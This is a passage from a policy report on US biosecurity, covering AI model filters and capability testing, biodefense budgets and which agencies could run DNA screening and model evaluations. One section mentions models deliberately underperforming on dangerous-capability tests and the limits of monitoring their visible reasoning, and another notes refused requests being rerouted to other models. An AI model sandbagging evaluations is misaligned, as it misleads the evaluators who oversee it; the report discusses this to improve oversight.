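Tests of a filter also can't show whether it is turned on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not covered 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

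Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That is probably right, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5 having detected the dangerous conversations, since staff read only 92 of them. Anthropic also wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors before April 2026. An inspector might have found the gap sooner by checking which users the filters covered than by testing the filters' accuracy.

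Cases of real misuse also help test safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported banning scientists in five cases that could have supported biological weapons development. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about avian influenza. Filters kept the researcher on weaker models, and Anthropic estimated that the AI gave only limited help, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In another, the filter worked as designed and blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya virus, but the user's platform could send refused requests to other companies' models.

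These cases don't show how many people the filters missed or whether the scientists were dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said it couldn't assert that the scientists meant harm. Anthropic also said the cases were evidence of its models' capability but could not show that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon.

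### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, so tests of those safeguards are of little use in assessing the model's risk. The developer therefore has to base the decision to publish on what the model can do without them.

Meta followed that logic for Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes three groups of biological and chemical tests: public tests, private tests of knowledge that has both good and bad uses, and private tests of tasks that correspond directly to making harmful agents. Meta concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to create additional risk of a catastrophe. That is plausible for a programming model, and it makes sense to judge the additional risk because other capable models were already public.

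The same approach would be less convincing for a stronger general model. Other people can train an open model on new biological data or connect it to better tools, so evaluators have to guess what it could do after those changes, in addition to measuring its current capabilities. Evaluators could do some of that training themselves before release and test the result.

Meta's categories also show why a regulator would need common definitions. Its "CB1" refers to spreading medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, while Anthropic's "CB-1" refers to help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. The two companies could rate the same model differently while each following its own rules.

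### What a regulator could infer from a score

If a chatbot can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, it probably can't coach a beginner through the work. A low score can rule out some risks if the model was trying and had enough time, but neither condition is guaranteed. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this check relies on the tested model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision about Opus 4.6 but that its process won't reliably work for later models.

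Tight limits on time and money can also lower a model's score. In one Anthropic test of RNA sequence design, human participants get two to three hours. The model gets two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), which cost $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. A few hours of a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars, and a serious attacker might spend thousands on computing. Anthropic could run the test with several budgets and publish how the score changes. If the score kept rising with larger budgets, the original low score would mostly reflect the budget.

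A low score also doesn't rule out risks the test doesn't cover. A virology exam, for example, can't assess a genome model such as Evo 2. Leading chatbots now beat experts on virology questions, so a low score from one of them would be surprising, and a regulator should check the test for faults before accepting the result.

The evidence on high scores is more mixed. According to Anthropic, Claude went from scoring below the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring above them within a year. The Active Site participants were using models of that generation, and AI did not help them finish the three core tasks. This is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't establish that a model will greatly help beginners in a laboratory.

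In research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute checked in a laboratory that such plans could work. Its internal studies also found that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Writing a workable plan is only part of making a virus, so these findings don't contradict the Active Site trial. They suggest that models with high scores often provide some real help, especially in choosing and planning a method.

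Mueller and Donoughe, who build such tests, call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question. A regulator could reasonably clear a model for one kind of risk after a low score on a well-run test. After a high score, it should require expert red-teaming and, for a closed model, an independent attempt to defeat the safeguards. For an open-weight model, it would have to compare the help the model offers with what people can already download.

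## What has been requested, enacted and spent on biodefense

The administration has asked Congress two years in a row to cut the main civilian biodefense budgets, and Congress has not done so. But the administration has reduced biodefense in other ways, by canceling contracts and grants that Congress had already funded and by losing or dismissing many of the people who ran the programs. Congress may make one large cut, to hospital preparedness, in the unfinished fiscal 2027 budget.

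### The annual figures

The table shows the largest biodefense lines at HHS, in millions of dollars. Figures for ASPR's programs through the 2027 request come from its full budget justification. Most of the House figures come from the draft bill that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) took up in June. A dash marks a figure missing from the budget documents cited in this section.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | House bill for 2027 |
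|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA research, including staff | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 | 1,060 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 | 880 |
| Strategic National Stockpile, including staff | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Hospital preparedness | 305 | 307 | 30 | 70 |
| Hospital grants to states (part of the line above) | 240 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| All of ASPR | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 | 3,649 |
| CDC emergency preparedness | – | – | – | 924 |
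| NIAID | – | 6,585 | – | 6,604 |

The administration's request has been a poor predictor of what Congress enacts. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $2,826 million for ASPR, 22 percent less than the agency had received the year before. The House version of the appropriations bill provided $3,510 million and the Senate version $3,617 million. Congress enacted $3,693 million, which was more than either version and 1.8 percent more than in 2025, though that increase probably didn't keep up with inflation.

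The 2026 funding was also late, as Trump did not sign the law until February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year. Congressional negotiators wrote the final text, and neither the full House nor the full Senate had taken up its own version, according to Holohan's *Final and Steady*. A committee bill can therefore shape the final budget even if it never reaches the floor.

For 2027 the administration requested $511 million more for ASPR than it did the year before, but the request is still 10 percent below the enacted level. It proposed deeper cuts elsewhere in HHS, reducing the NIH's budget by more than 10 percent and the CDC's by nearly half, according to the *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. The House committee rejected both of these cuts.

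### How large the proposed BARDA cut is

The size of the proposed cut to BARDA's research line depends on how staff costs are counted. ASPR's public summary page lists $1,050 million in 2026 and $654 million in the 2027 request, a drop of $396 million, or 38 percent. About $106 million of that drop is staff costs that would move to a new line called Program Management and Operations, from which the administration wants to pay most of ASPR's employees.

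Excluding staff costs, BARDA's program money would fall from $944 million to $654 million, a cut of $290 million, or 31 percent. This is the best figure for a company or laboratory that hopes for a BARDA contract. The table above includes staff costs in every column because the House bill still funds BARDA's administrative expenses from the research line.

The same transfer makes the stockpile appear to lose $62 million. Its program budget would in fact stay at exactly the 2026 level.

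ASPR's multiyear budget defines BARDA more broadly than the table does. It apparently adds Project BioShield and pandemic influenza money to the research line, which would explain why it lists $2.1 billion for BARDA in 2025 while the table lists $1,015 million. Under the broader definition, the 2027 request would cut BARDA by 19 percent, from about $2.2 billion to $1.8 billion. The proposal could accurately be described as a cut of 38, 31 or 19 percent. The 38 percent figure is the least useful because more than a quarter of that cut comes from an accounting change.

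The total row on the summary page also mistakenly repeats the 2025 figure for ASPR, $3,628 million, in the 2026 column. The full justification gives $3,693 million, and the House committee's figures for the agency agree. Anyone using the summary page's total would calculate a proposed cut to the whole agency of $291 million instead of the correct $356 million.

### What the House committee chose

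Republicans and Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee have described the same bill in nearly opposite terms, and both descriptions are accurate. The Republican majority's summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), emphasizes a proposed $105 million increase for medical countermeasures: $60 million for the stockpile, $30 million for Project BioShield, $10 million for BARDA's research and $5 million for pandemic influenza.

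The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, reports a $44 million cut to ASPR as a whole. According to NACCHO, which represents local health departments, the hospital line would lose $237 million, and the grants to states would end because of what the committee calls funding constraints. The overall cut is smaller because the committee had enough money to raise several other ASPR lines, so the hospital cut reflects the committee's priorities as well as a tight budget.

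Congress kept the hospital grants in 2026 when the administration first proposed ending them, so the committee's decision is a change from that position. It is also hard to reconcile with the bill's spending on vaccines and drugs, because a larger stockpile is less useful if the hospitals that receive the products haven't planned how to treat a surge of infectious patients. The bill protects some other programs that the administration would cut or end. It keeps the Medical Reserve Corps at $6 million and adds $3 million for the network of centers that treat diseases such as Ebola.

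The bill would also stop ASPR from buying medical equipment, drugs or services from Chinese-owned companies unless no other source is available. This may make supply more secure in a crisis. But American products often cost more, so some of the stockpile's extra money might only cover higher prices.

The CDC's total is an especially poor measure of biodefense. The House bill would cut the agency by $1 billion, to $8.1 billion, but by NACCHO's figures $793 million of the cut would come from domestic HIV prevention and research. The bill would add $184 million for CDC programs that prepare for and respond to health threats. It would also raise the CDC's rapid response reserve for infectious diseases from $25 million to $35 million and fully fund the administration's request for Biothreat Radar, a program to detect new and dangerous pathogens early. The administration is asking for more money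 for at least one kind of detection while proposing a much smaller CDC.

The administration requested a $5.2 billion cut to the NIH (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*). The House committee instead approved a $100 million increase, including $19 million for NIAID. It approved the whole bill 34 to 28 along party lines.

### The unfinished budget for 2027

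No spending bill for fiscal 2027 had become law by November 30. The House had passed three of the 12 annual bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A continuing resolution that Trump signed on September 2 keeps agencies open until December 11. If Congress doesn't act by then, funding will lapse for the third time in 2026 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

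The Senate committee postponed its work on the bills in June and released the text of its health bill on November 16. The bill would give the NIH $49 billion, slightly more than the House version, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*. The bill would also keep the CDC's global health programs at their 2026 level, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Those programs matter for biodefense because they help other countries find outbreaks before travelers carry them to the United States.

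Another continuing resolution is the most likely next step. The White House budget office has sent Congress a list of exceptions for a resolution that would run through March 31, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) by the law firm Akin. The exceptions Akin describes include ones for missile defense, submarines, munitions, NASA and military health, but none for civilian biodefense. Some Democrats want a shorter extension.

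The current stopgap funds BARDA at roughly the 2026 rate. If the agency receives its money evenly over the year, it will get about $207 million for the 72 days through December 11. While the stopgap lasts, the proposed cut has no effect and the states' hospital grants still have a budget. But an extension through March would delay expansions such as Biothreat Radar for half the fiscal year.

The delay also changes who will decide, because Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House committee, has called 11 of its 12 bills "deeply flawed", according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A Democratic Congress would probably be more willing to keep the hospital grants, but any spending bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so the grants are not safe.

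### Money that Congress provided and agencies didn't spend as planned

The table does not reflect BARDA's canceled mRNA projects. Its 2025 column shows the $1,015 million that Congress enacted for BARDA, but HHS announced about $500 million in cancellations with less than two months left in the fiscal year. Subtracting the full $500 million from the 2025 figure would be wrong, because some of the proposals had never become contracts and HHS could spend the money on other work. The cancellations still affected vaccine developers far more than any change Congress made to BARDA's budget that year.

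Tables of annual spending also leave out the $11.4 billion in Covid-era funds that HHS planned to reclaim in March 2025, because Congress provided the money in emergency laws. The sum is more than three times ASPR's annual budget. HHS could reasonably argue that temporary money should end with the emergency, but for a health department that had used it to hire disease investigators, losing the money early meant losing those staff.

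The White House can more easily withhold money that expires sooner. Under the House bill, BARDA's research money would remain available for two years, and the money for Project BioShield and the stockpile would not expire. The CDC's preparedness money would generally expire after one year, so it is more vulnerable to a "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress responds. DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate committee, regard pocket rescissions as violating the Impoundment Control Act, the main law against withholding funds. Akin expects them to insist on restrictions.

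Republican appropriators are worried about this too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* would require a monthly list of grants whose scheduled renewal was more than 14 days late, with a reason for each delay. Agencies would also have to consult the committee at least four weeks before announcing certain program changes. The bill itself would require agencies to follow the amounts in the committee's tables, according to KFF. These rules would let Congress notice an undisclosed cut within weeks, rather than after the year ends.

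The House bill would give NIAID slightly more money than it received in 2026, but the institute's leaders are moving away from biodefense and pandemic preparedness. The bill reserves at least $270 million of that money for universal flu vaccines and mostly lets the institute decide how to spend the rest. NIAID's biodefense research could therefore shrink even if Congress funds the institute in full.

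### Staff losses

The CDC has lost about a quarter of its staff since the start of 2025. The October 2025 dismissals account for only a small part of this loss, because the agency withdrew more than half of the notices. The NIH has lost almost 20 percent of its staff.

Losses like these can be invisible in an enacted budget. GAO's figures for fiscal 2024 imply that the CDC passed roughly $650 million of its preparedness money to health departments. Those grants could continue at the same level with far fewer people at the CDC to advise the recipients, run specialized laboratory tests or investigate an unusual cluster of illness. The effect may not become obvious until several outbreaks happen at once.

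ASPR's budget assumes 950 full-time positions in 2025, 2026 and 2027, so the 2027 request doesn't include a staffing cut. But positions in a budget are only estimates, and some may be vacant.

Smaller biosecurity teams have closed, including the Homeland Security office that ran BioWatch. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would fold its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other offices. Some of the analysts presumably kept doing the same work, so neither closure shows how much capacity the government lost. But a team without its own director or budget line is easier to shrink later and harder for Congress to monitor.

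After these losses, a large budget increase for the CDC would accomplish little in its first year if the agency had to spend that year rehiring. Restoring experienced staff may at first help more than expanding the programs they used to run.

### Defense, Homeland Security and the missing total

The Pentagon's main biodefense spending is through its Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which has received more than $1 billion a year. The program pays for protective suits, detectors and drugs that often work against both chemical and biological weapons, so the biological share cannot be separated precisely. At Homeland Security, the BioWatch air samplers have cost roughly $80 million a year. Spending on the department's other biological work is harder to track now that Congress has divided the office that managed much of it. Comparing that office's budget before and after 2026 would show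 a drop to zero, even though some of its programs continue.

No current government-wide total for biodefense funding appears to be public. The House bill would give ASPR $3.6 billion and CDC preparedness $0.9 billion. About a third of NIAID's budget has gone to emerging diseases and biodefense, which would add $2.2 billion. That makes a partial HHS total of about $6.8 billion, which excludes the Food and Drug Administration and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Agriculture. The share of NIAID's budget that goes to this work is probably falling.

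Budget labels make any total less reliable. ASPR's drug-manufacturing money is in the "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line, which would grow from $10 million to $327 million. A count based on program names would record this as a $317 million increase in biodefense, but might leave out a CDC laboratory that identifies unusual infections. Congress could ask the White House budget office to publish a single annual list of requested, enacted and actual spending for every program. The agencies would have to agree on what counts as biodefense, but even an imperfect definition would be useful if it stayed the same from year to year.

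### Whether preparedness spending pays off

ASPR measures BARDA's success mainly by how many products the Food and Drug Administration approves. BARDA had supported 109 approvals by January 2026. Ten of these came in fiscal 2025, against a target of four. Emergency funds, as well as the annual budget, helped pay for them. BARDA also aimed to have one new product ready that year for the FDA to consider for emergency use, but had none. It advised 80 manufacturers, five more than its target, but has lowered that target to 45 for 2026 and 2027.

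ASPR calls the approved products a significant return on investment. They are evidence that BARDA can bring products to approval. But the count includes diagnostic tests and devices as well as vaccines, and it doesn't show how many lives any of them saved. There is even less evidence for the hospital grants, because of the poor tracking that GAO criticized.

No one can observe a pandemic that was prevented, so any estimate of the return on biodefense spending has to assume how often pandemics occur. Suppose a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, which killed 1.2 million Americans, strikes every 50 years, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, which is lower than the values federal agencies commonly use. The House bill would give BARDA's research $300 million more than the request. Repeated every year for 50 years, that difference comes to $15 billion, which would pay for itself if it prevented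 1,500 deaths in the pandemic, or about one in 800.

The spending in the professional judgment estimate of ASPR's multiyear budget would have to prevent many more deaths to be worth its cost. It exceeds flat funding by about $11 billion a year, or $558 billion over 50 years. To break even, the extra money would have to prevent about 56,000 deaths, or nearly 5 percent of Covid's toll. If such a pandemic came only once in 200 years, the figure would rise to 223,000 deaths, or 19 percent.

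These calculations leave out economic damage, smaller outbreaks and deaths in other countries. Including them would make the spending look better. The calculations also ignore that money is worth more now than decades later, and accounting for that would make the spending look worse. The main unknown is how many deaths extra spending would prevent. Covid vaccines saved a great many lives, but Congress funded most of the vaccine effort with emergency money after the outbreak began, so it is hard to tell how much earlier annual budgets contributed.

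The case against the $290 million cut to BARDA's programs is therefore fairly strong, because even a very small benefit would justify the spending. The case for the full professional judgment budget is much weaker. Getting vaccines months earlier could plausibly prevent 5 percent of deaths, but there is no good evidence that this list of purchases would achieve that. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by increasing the budget in stages and funding realistic exercises in which agencies have to identify an unfamiliar pathogen and deliver supplies to hospitals by a deadline.

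## Which institutions could run screening and model testing

Mandatory DNA screening would need a government body to write technical standards, inspect suppliers and punish those that don't comply. Mandatory testing of AI models would need officials who can access unreleased models and judge how much they help with biology. The administration has assigned most of the screening work to NIST, and most proposals for model testing rely on CAISI, which is part of NIST. Both have useful expertise but lack the money and legal power to do all of this work.

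### The candidates

The Commerce Department has the most supporters. S. 3741 would have it write the screening rules, and NTI wants it to review those rules every two years and NIST to test the screeners. EBRC urged the White House to fund NIST and direct it to work with private companies on screening. Sherwood Randall would let CAISI or another federal body set the standards for AI models.

None of the main screening bills would put HHS in charge, although it has advised DNA suppliers since 2010. The closest proposal is Sherwood Randall's, for a coordinating team at HHS. Homeland Security has even less support for this role. According to National Law Review, the two bills from September 2026 would give the department 45 days to plan how to protect biotechnology facilities and would make its cybersecurity agency, CISA, responsible for securing genetic data systems. Neither bill would have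 the department check DNA orders.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a single new biosecurity agency. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would rely on private auditors licensed by CAISI to examine AI companies. Mehta and Hopkins recommend expanding the American industry that sells DNA screening services and building on NIST's tests.

| | Commerce (NIST and CAISI) | HHS | Homeland Security | New agency | Private evaluators under federal standards |
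|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to compel | Strong over exports, none over domestic DNA sales or model tests | Strong over listed pathogens, weak over other DNA, none over models | Strong at the border, weak elsewhere | Whatever Congress grants | None, unless a law makes companies admit them |
| Biological expertise | Good for DNA screening, thin for AI models | The best in government | Some, now spread among several offices | Would have to recruit it | Excellent in a few small groups |
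| Classified threat information | Limited, since CAISI leads unclassified tests | Some | Good | Possible, but takes time to arrange | Little without security clearances |
| Independence | Weak, because Commerce promotes American industry | Mixed, because it funds many DNA buyers | Fairly good | Potentially the best | Weak if the company picks and pays them |
| Money | Small budgets, with a cut proposed for biotechnology | Large budget, but heavy staff losses | Hard to trace since Congress dissolved the main office | None yet | Fees or donations |
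| Durability | Weak without a statute | Strong for pathogen rules, weak for screening guidance | Fairly strong for existing duties | Strong once established | Depends on contracts |

No existing institution does well on every criterion. HHS has the strongest expertise in biology, and the CDC's select agent staff already register and inspect laboratories. But the CDC has lost about a quarter of its employees, and HHS has no office that specializes in testing frontier models. Homeland Security has better access to threat information and fewer ties to the industry, but it would have to rebuild a biological staff soon after Congress broke one up.

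The Department of Energy is a serious candidate for testing AI models, but not for running screening. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put it in charge of model testing, and its laboratories handle classified weapons work and have biologists and very large computers. But the department also leads the Genesis Mission, so it would be testing the same technology it is trying to spread through American science.

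### Commerce as both promoter and regulator

NIST describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* justifies a larger CAISI partly by the goal of "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". That goal would put CAISI in an awkward position if a leading American model failed a biological test a week before release.

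NIST's closeness to industry also has advantages. EBRC reports that companies generally support the passing scores NIST has set for its screening tests. A supplier is also more likely to tell NIST's scientists about a weakness in its software if those scientists can't fine it.

Commerce could keep this cooperation by giving enforcement to another part of the department, most obviously the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already licenses exports of pathogens and benchtop synthesizers and investigates companies that break export rules. S. 3741 gives the power to the secretary of commerce, so the secretary could have NIST test suppliers and the bureau pursue those that fail. The bureau knows less biology than HHS, but its investigators could rely on NIST's test results. This arrangement wouldn't remove the conflict for AI models, because the secretary would still oversee both the testers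 and the department's promotion of AI exports.

### A single biosecurity agency

A new agency could put the rules for pathogens, DNA orders and AI models under one director, whom Congress could hold responsible when something went wrong. It would also have no industry to promote. Congress wanted the same separation in nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its safety work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, which protects it somewhat from annual budget fights.

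A new biosecurity agency would take years to become useful. Congress would have to move staff and legal powers out of several departments, whose leaders and congressional committees would resist. Most of the experts the agency needs now work at the CDC, NIST and the national laboratories, so those offices would get weaker while it was still hiring. One agency also might not do each job well, because staff who know how to inspect a high-containment laboratory may not know how to test a language model.

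S. 3741 would take a smaller first step. The bill would require an assessment of all federal biosecurity authorities and a plan to streamline them, which the executive branch would have to start carrying out under existing law, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). That sequence seems right because screening rules are urgent and Commerce could issue them within a year, while Congress could use the assessment to decide whether a merger is worth the disruption.

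### What NIST has to spend

NSTM-6 makes nearly all of the screening duties it gives NIST "subject to the availability of funding", and Wang reports that the government assigned the work without enough money for it. NIST prepared its 2027 budget request months before the policy came out, so the request includes no new money for the policy.

The table shows the most important budget lines, in millions of dollars. Earmarks are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, such as a university building, and they pay for little of NIST's own work. A dash means the committees' summaries don't include the figure.

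| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIST, with earmarks | 1,847 | 854 | about 1,300 | about 1,100 (may exclude earmarks) |
| NIST research, without earmarks | 844 | 729 | 725 | – |
| NIST biotechnology | 57 | 38 | – | – |
| NIST artificial intelligence | 56 | 73 | – | – |
| CAISI (part of the line above) | 11 | 27 | – | – |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 235 | 450 | 450 | 414 |

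*House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the House committee's bill would keep NASA's budget flat, cut the National Science Foundation's by 20 percent and take about $320 million from NOAA, the weather and ocean agency. Together, these three agencies and NIST would lose about 6 percent. Mondaq (2026) puts the committee's cut to science agencies, including NIST, at 31 percent, but that figure looks wrong for the group.

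Excluding earmarks, NIST's research account would lose $119 million, or 14 percent, based on figures in House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. That is slightly more than the administration proposed to cut. The research account is a better measure than NIST's total funding, which would fall by about 30 percent, because roughly 70 percent of the drop in the total comes from reduced earmarks.

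The Senate figure comes from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which doesn't specify whether the $1.1 billion includes earmarks. NIST would lose about 7 percent of its ordinary budget if the figure excludes earmarks, and possibly much more if it includes them.

The proposed cut to NIST's biotechnology budget is the most worrying for screening, because that budget probably pays for much of the relevant work. Congress raised it from $41 million in 2025 to $57 million in 2026, and the administration wants to reduce it to $38 million. NIST would keep all 150 positions but spend less on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment. NIST lists drugs, specialty chemicals and biomaterials as priorities in its explanation of the cut, but does not mention DNA screening.

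H.R. 3029 would provide $5 million a year, but this would help less than new money would because, in the version on congress.wiki, it comes out of what Congress authorizes for NIST's laboratories anyway. NIST might therefore have to take it from other research. The $5 million would pay for about 25 experienced scientists at the salaries in NIST's budget, including benefits, and leave nothing for equipment. That might be enough to verify screening software, since NIST's published comparison covered only six tools. Placing test orders with suppliers all year would cost more.

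The sums are small by federal standards, and both bills would raise the Bureau of Industry and Security's funding by at least $179 million. Congress intends that increase mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, but it shows that appropriators can find money for a Commerce office when they consider its work important for security. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled. The stopgap law lets NIST continue its existing screening tests, but the usual ban on new programs could delay its new duties under NSTM-6, which take full effect in October 2027.

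### CAISI's budget, staff and departures

The budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 positions. The center's work would include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and studying Chinese models. Congress directed up to $10 million to the center in the 2026 spending law, according to Federal Budget IQ.

CAISI's planned jobs suggest biology would not be its main focus. They include two specialists in offensive hacking, two physical scientists and many AI researchers, but no job title includes "biologist". CAISI could hire biologists for some of the general research posts or borrow them from elsewhere in NIST. Listed salaries for senior scientists range from about $144,000 to $169,000, far below what AI companies pay people with similar skills.

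NIST also promises that a larger CAISI would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027, compared with four if its budget stays the same. That promise conflicts with reports that the White House told the center to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House in June asking it to let publication continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid insecure Chinese models. He also wanted CAISI to work with the National Security Agency, which helps run the classified cyber benchmark from the June executive order.

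CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took the job in April 2026 and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. According to MeriTalk, Fall's exit was the second change of leadership in three months. A company negotiating access for government testers would reasonably wonder who would lead CAISI when testing began.

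NIST as a whole has had two years of uncertainty about jobs. In February 2025 the administration reportedly planned to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Fortune, 2025). That October, Commerce laid off people at NIST and other agencies before a judge temporarily blocked the firings. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) gives two official totals for the whole department, about 440 and about 600, but no separate figure for NIST. NIST's main research account had 2,675 positions in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026. Many of the lost positions were probably vacant, since the account funded only 2,218 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025 and was expected to fund slightly more in 2026. The official numbers therefore show no collapse in staffing, though they don't measure how many experienced people left.

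### Private evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies have started to give outside evaluators much closer access than CAISI appears to have, judging by its published work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights.

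OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Biology does not seem to be the focus of either arrangement. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete, and Apollo for testing whether models deceive people. Transluce and Goodfire specialize in how models work internally. People with this access might still find a biological problem, such as the contractor accounts that Anthropic's filters missed for eleven months, but they would need a group like SecureBio to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus was any good. SecureBio's review of the Opus 4.6 report covered the biology but was much narrower,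 because it examined a document rather than the company.

The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out the most important difference, which is that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't send government examiners away. A company under financial pressure could end or reduce that access. METR now also works inside two of the leading companies, which lets it compare their practices but makes the public dependent on one small nonprofit.

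Federal standards could fix part of this. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration already approves private laboratories to certify electrical equipment used in workplaces, and audits those laboratories. NSTM-6 sets up a similar system for DNA, in which private screeners check orders and NIST checks the screeners. For AI models, CAISI could license evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a fee charged to every large developer. Developers would then pay for the testing without choosing their evaluators. Officials would still have to run any tests that use classified intelligence, or give some evaluators security clearances.

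This combination looks more practical than having CAISI do everything with $27 million. It would still need a statute, because evaluators without a legal right of entry can't examine a company that refuses, and the companies that most need evaluation are probably not the ones that have invited evaluators in.

### Washington and the states

Unlike CAISI and METR, state governments can compel companies to act. The question of who should test AI models has therefore become part of a dispute over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI.

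Congress does not appear to have passed a law preempting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. The Great American AI Act would override state laws, but it is still a draft.

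The best argument for one national rule is that states are poorly placed to test for biological risk. They have no access to classified intelligence, and few could hire people who understand both virology and frontier models. Developers also release the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country. If several states demanded different tests, companies would spend money on duplicate paperwork without making anyone safer. Gammack's warning about a patchwork of DNA rules applies here too.

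The argument for state action is that, for now, there would otherwise be no binding rules. The federal government has relied on voluntary reviews and a pledge without penalties, while states have at least made developers publish their safety plans. State laws also remain in force when the president changes, and Congress can learn from the states' mistakes. California's DNA law already shows the risk of copying a federal document that the White House can replace five weeks later.

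That DNA law would probably survive a ban on state AI laws because it regulates suppliers and machines, not AI. It might also be hard to challenge in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California set conditions for pork sold in the state even though most of the farms were elsewhere. The DNA law similarly covers what companies sell to Californians.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by preempting state rules only where a federal duty is already in force. For example, a federal law could replace state requirements for biological testing once CAISI or another body had the staff to run the tests, and let the state requirements return if Congress stopped funding that work. Companies would have a single standard and a good reason to lobby for the testing budget. A law that preempted state rules immediately but made federal testing "subject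 to the availability of funding" could leave no one testing the models.
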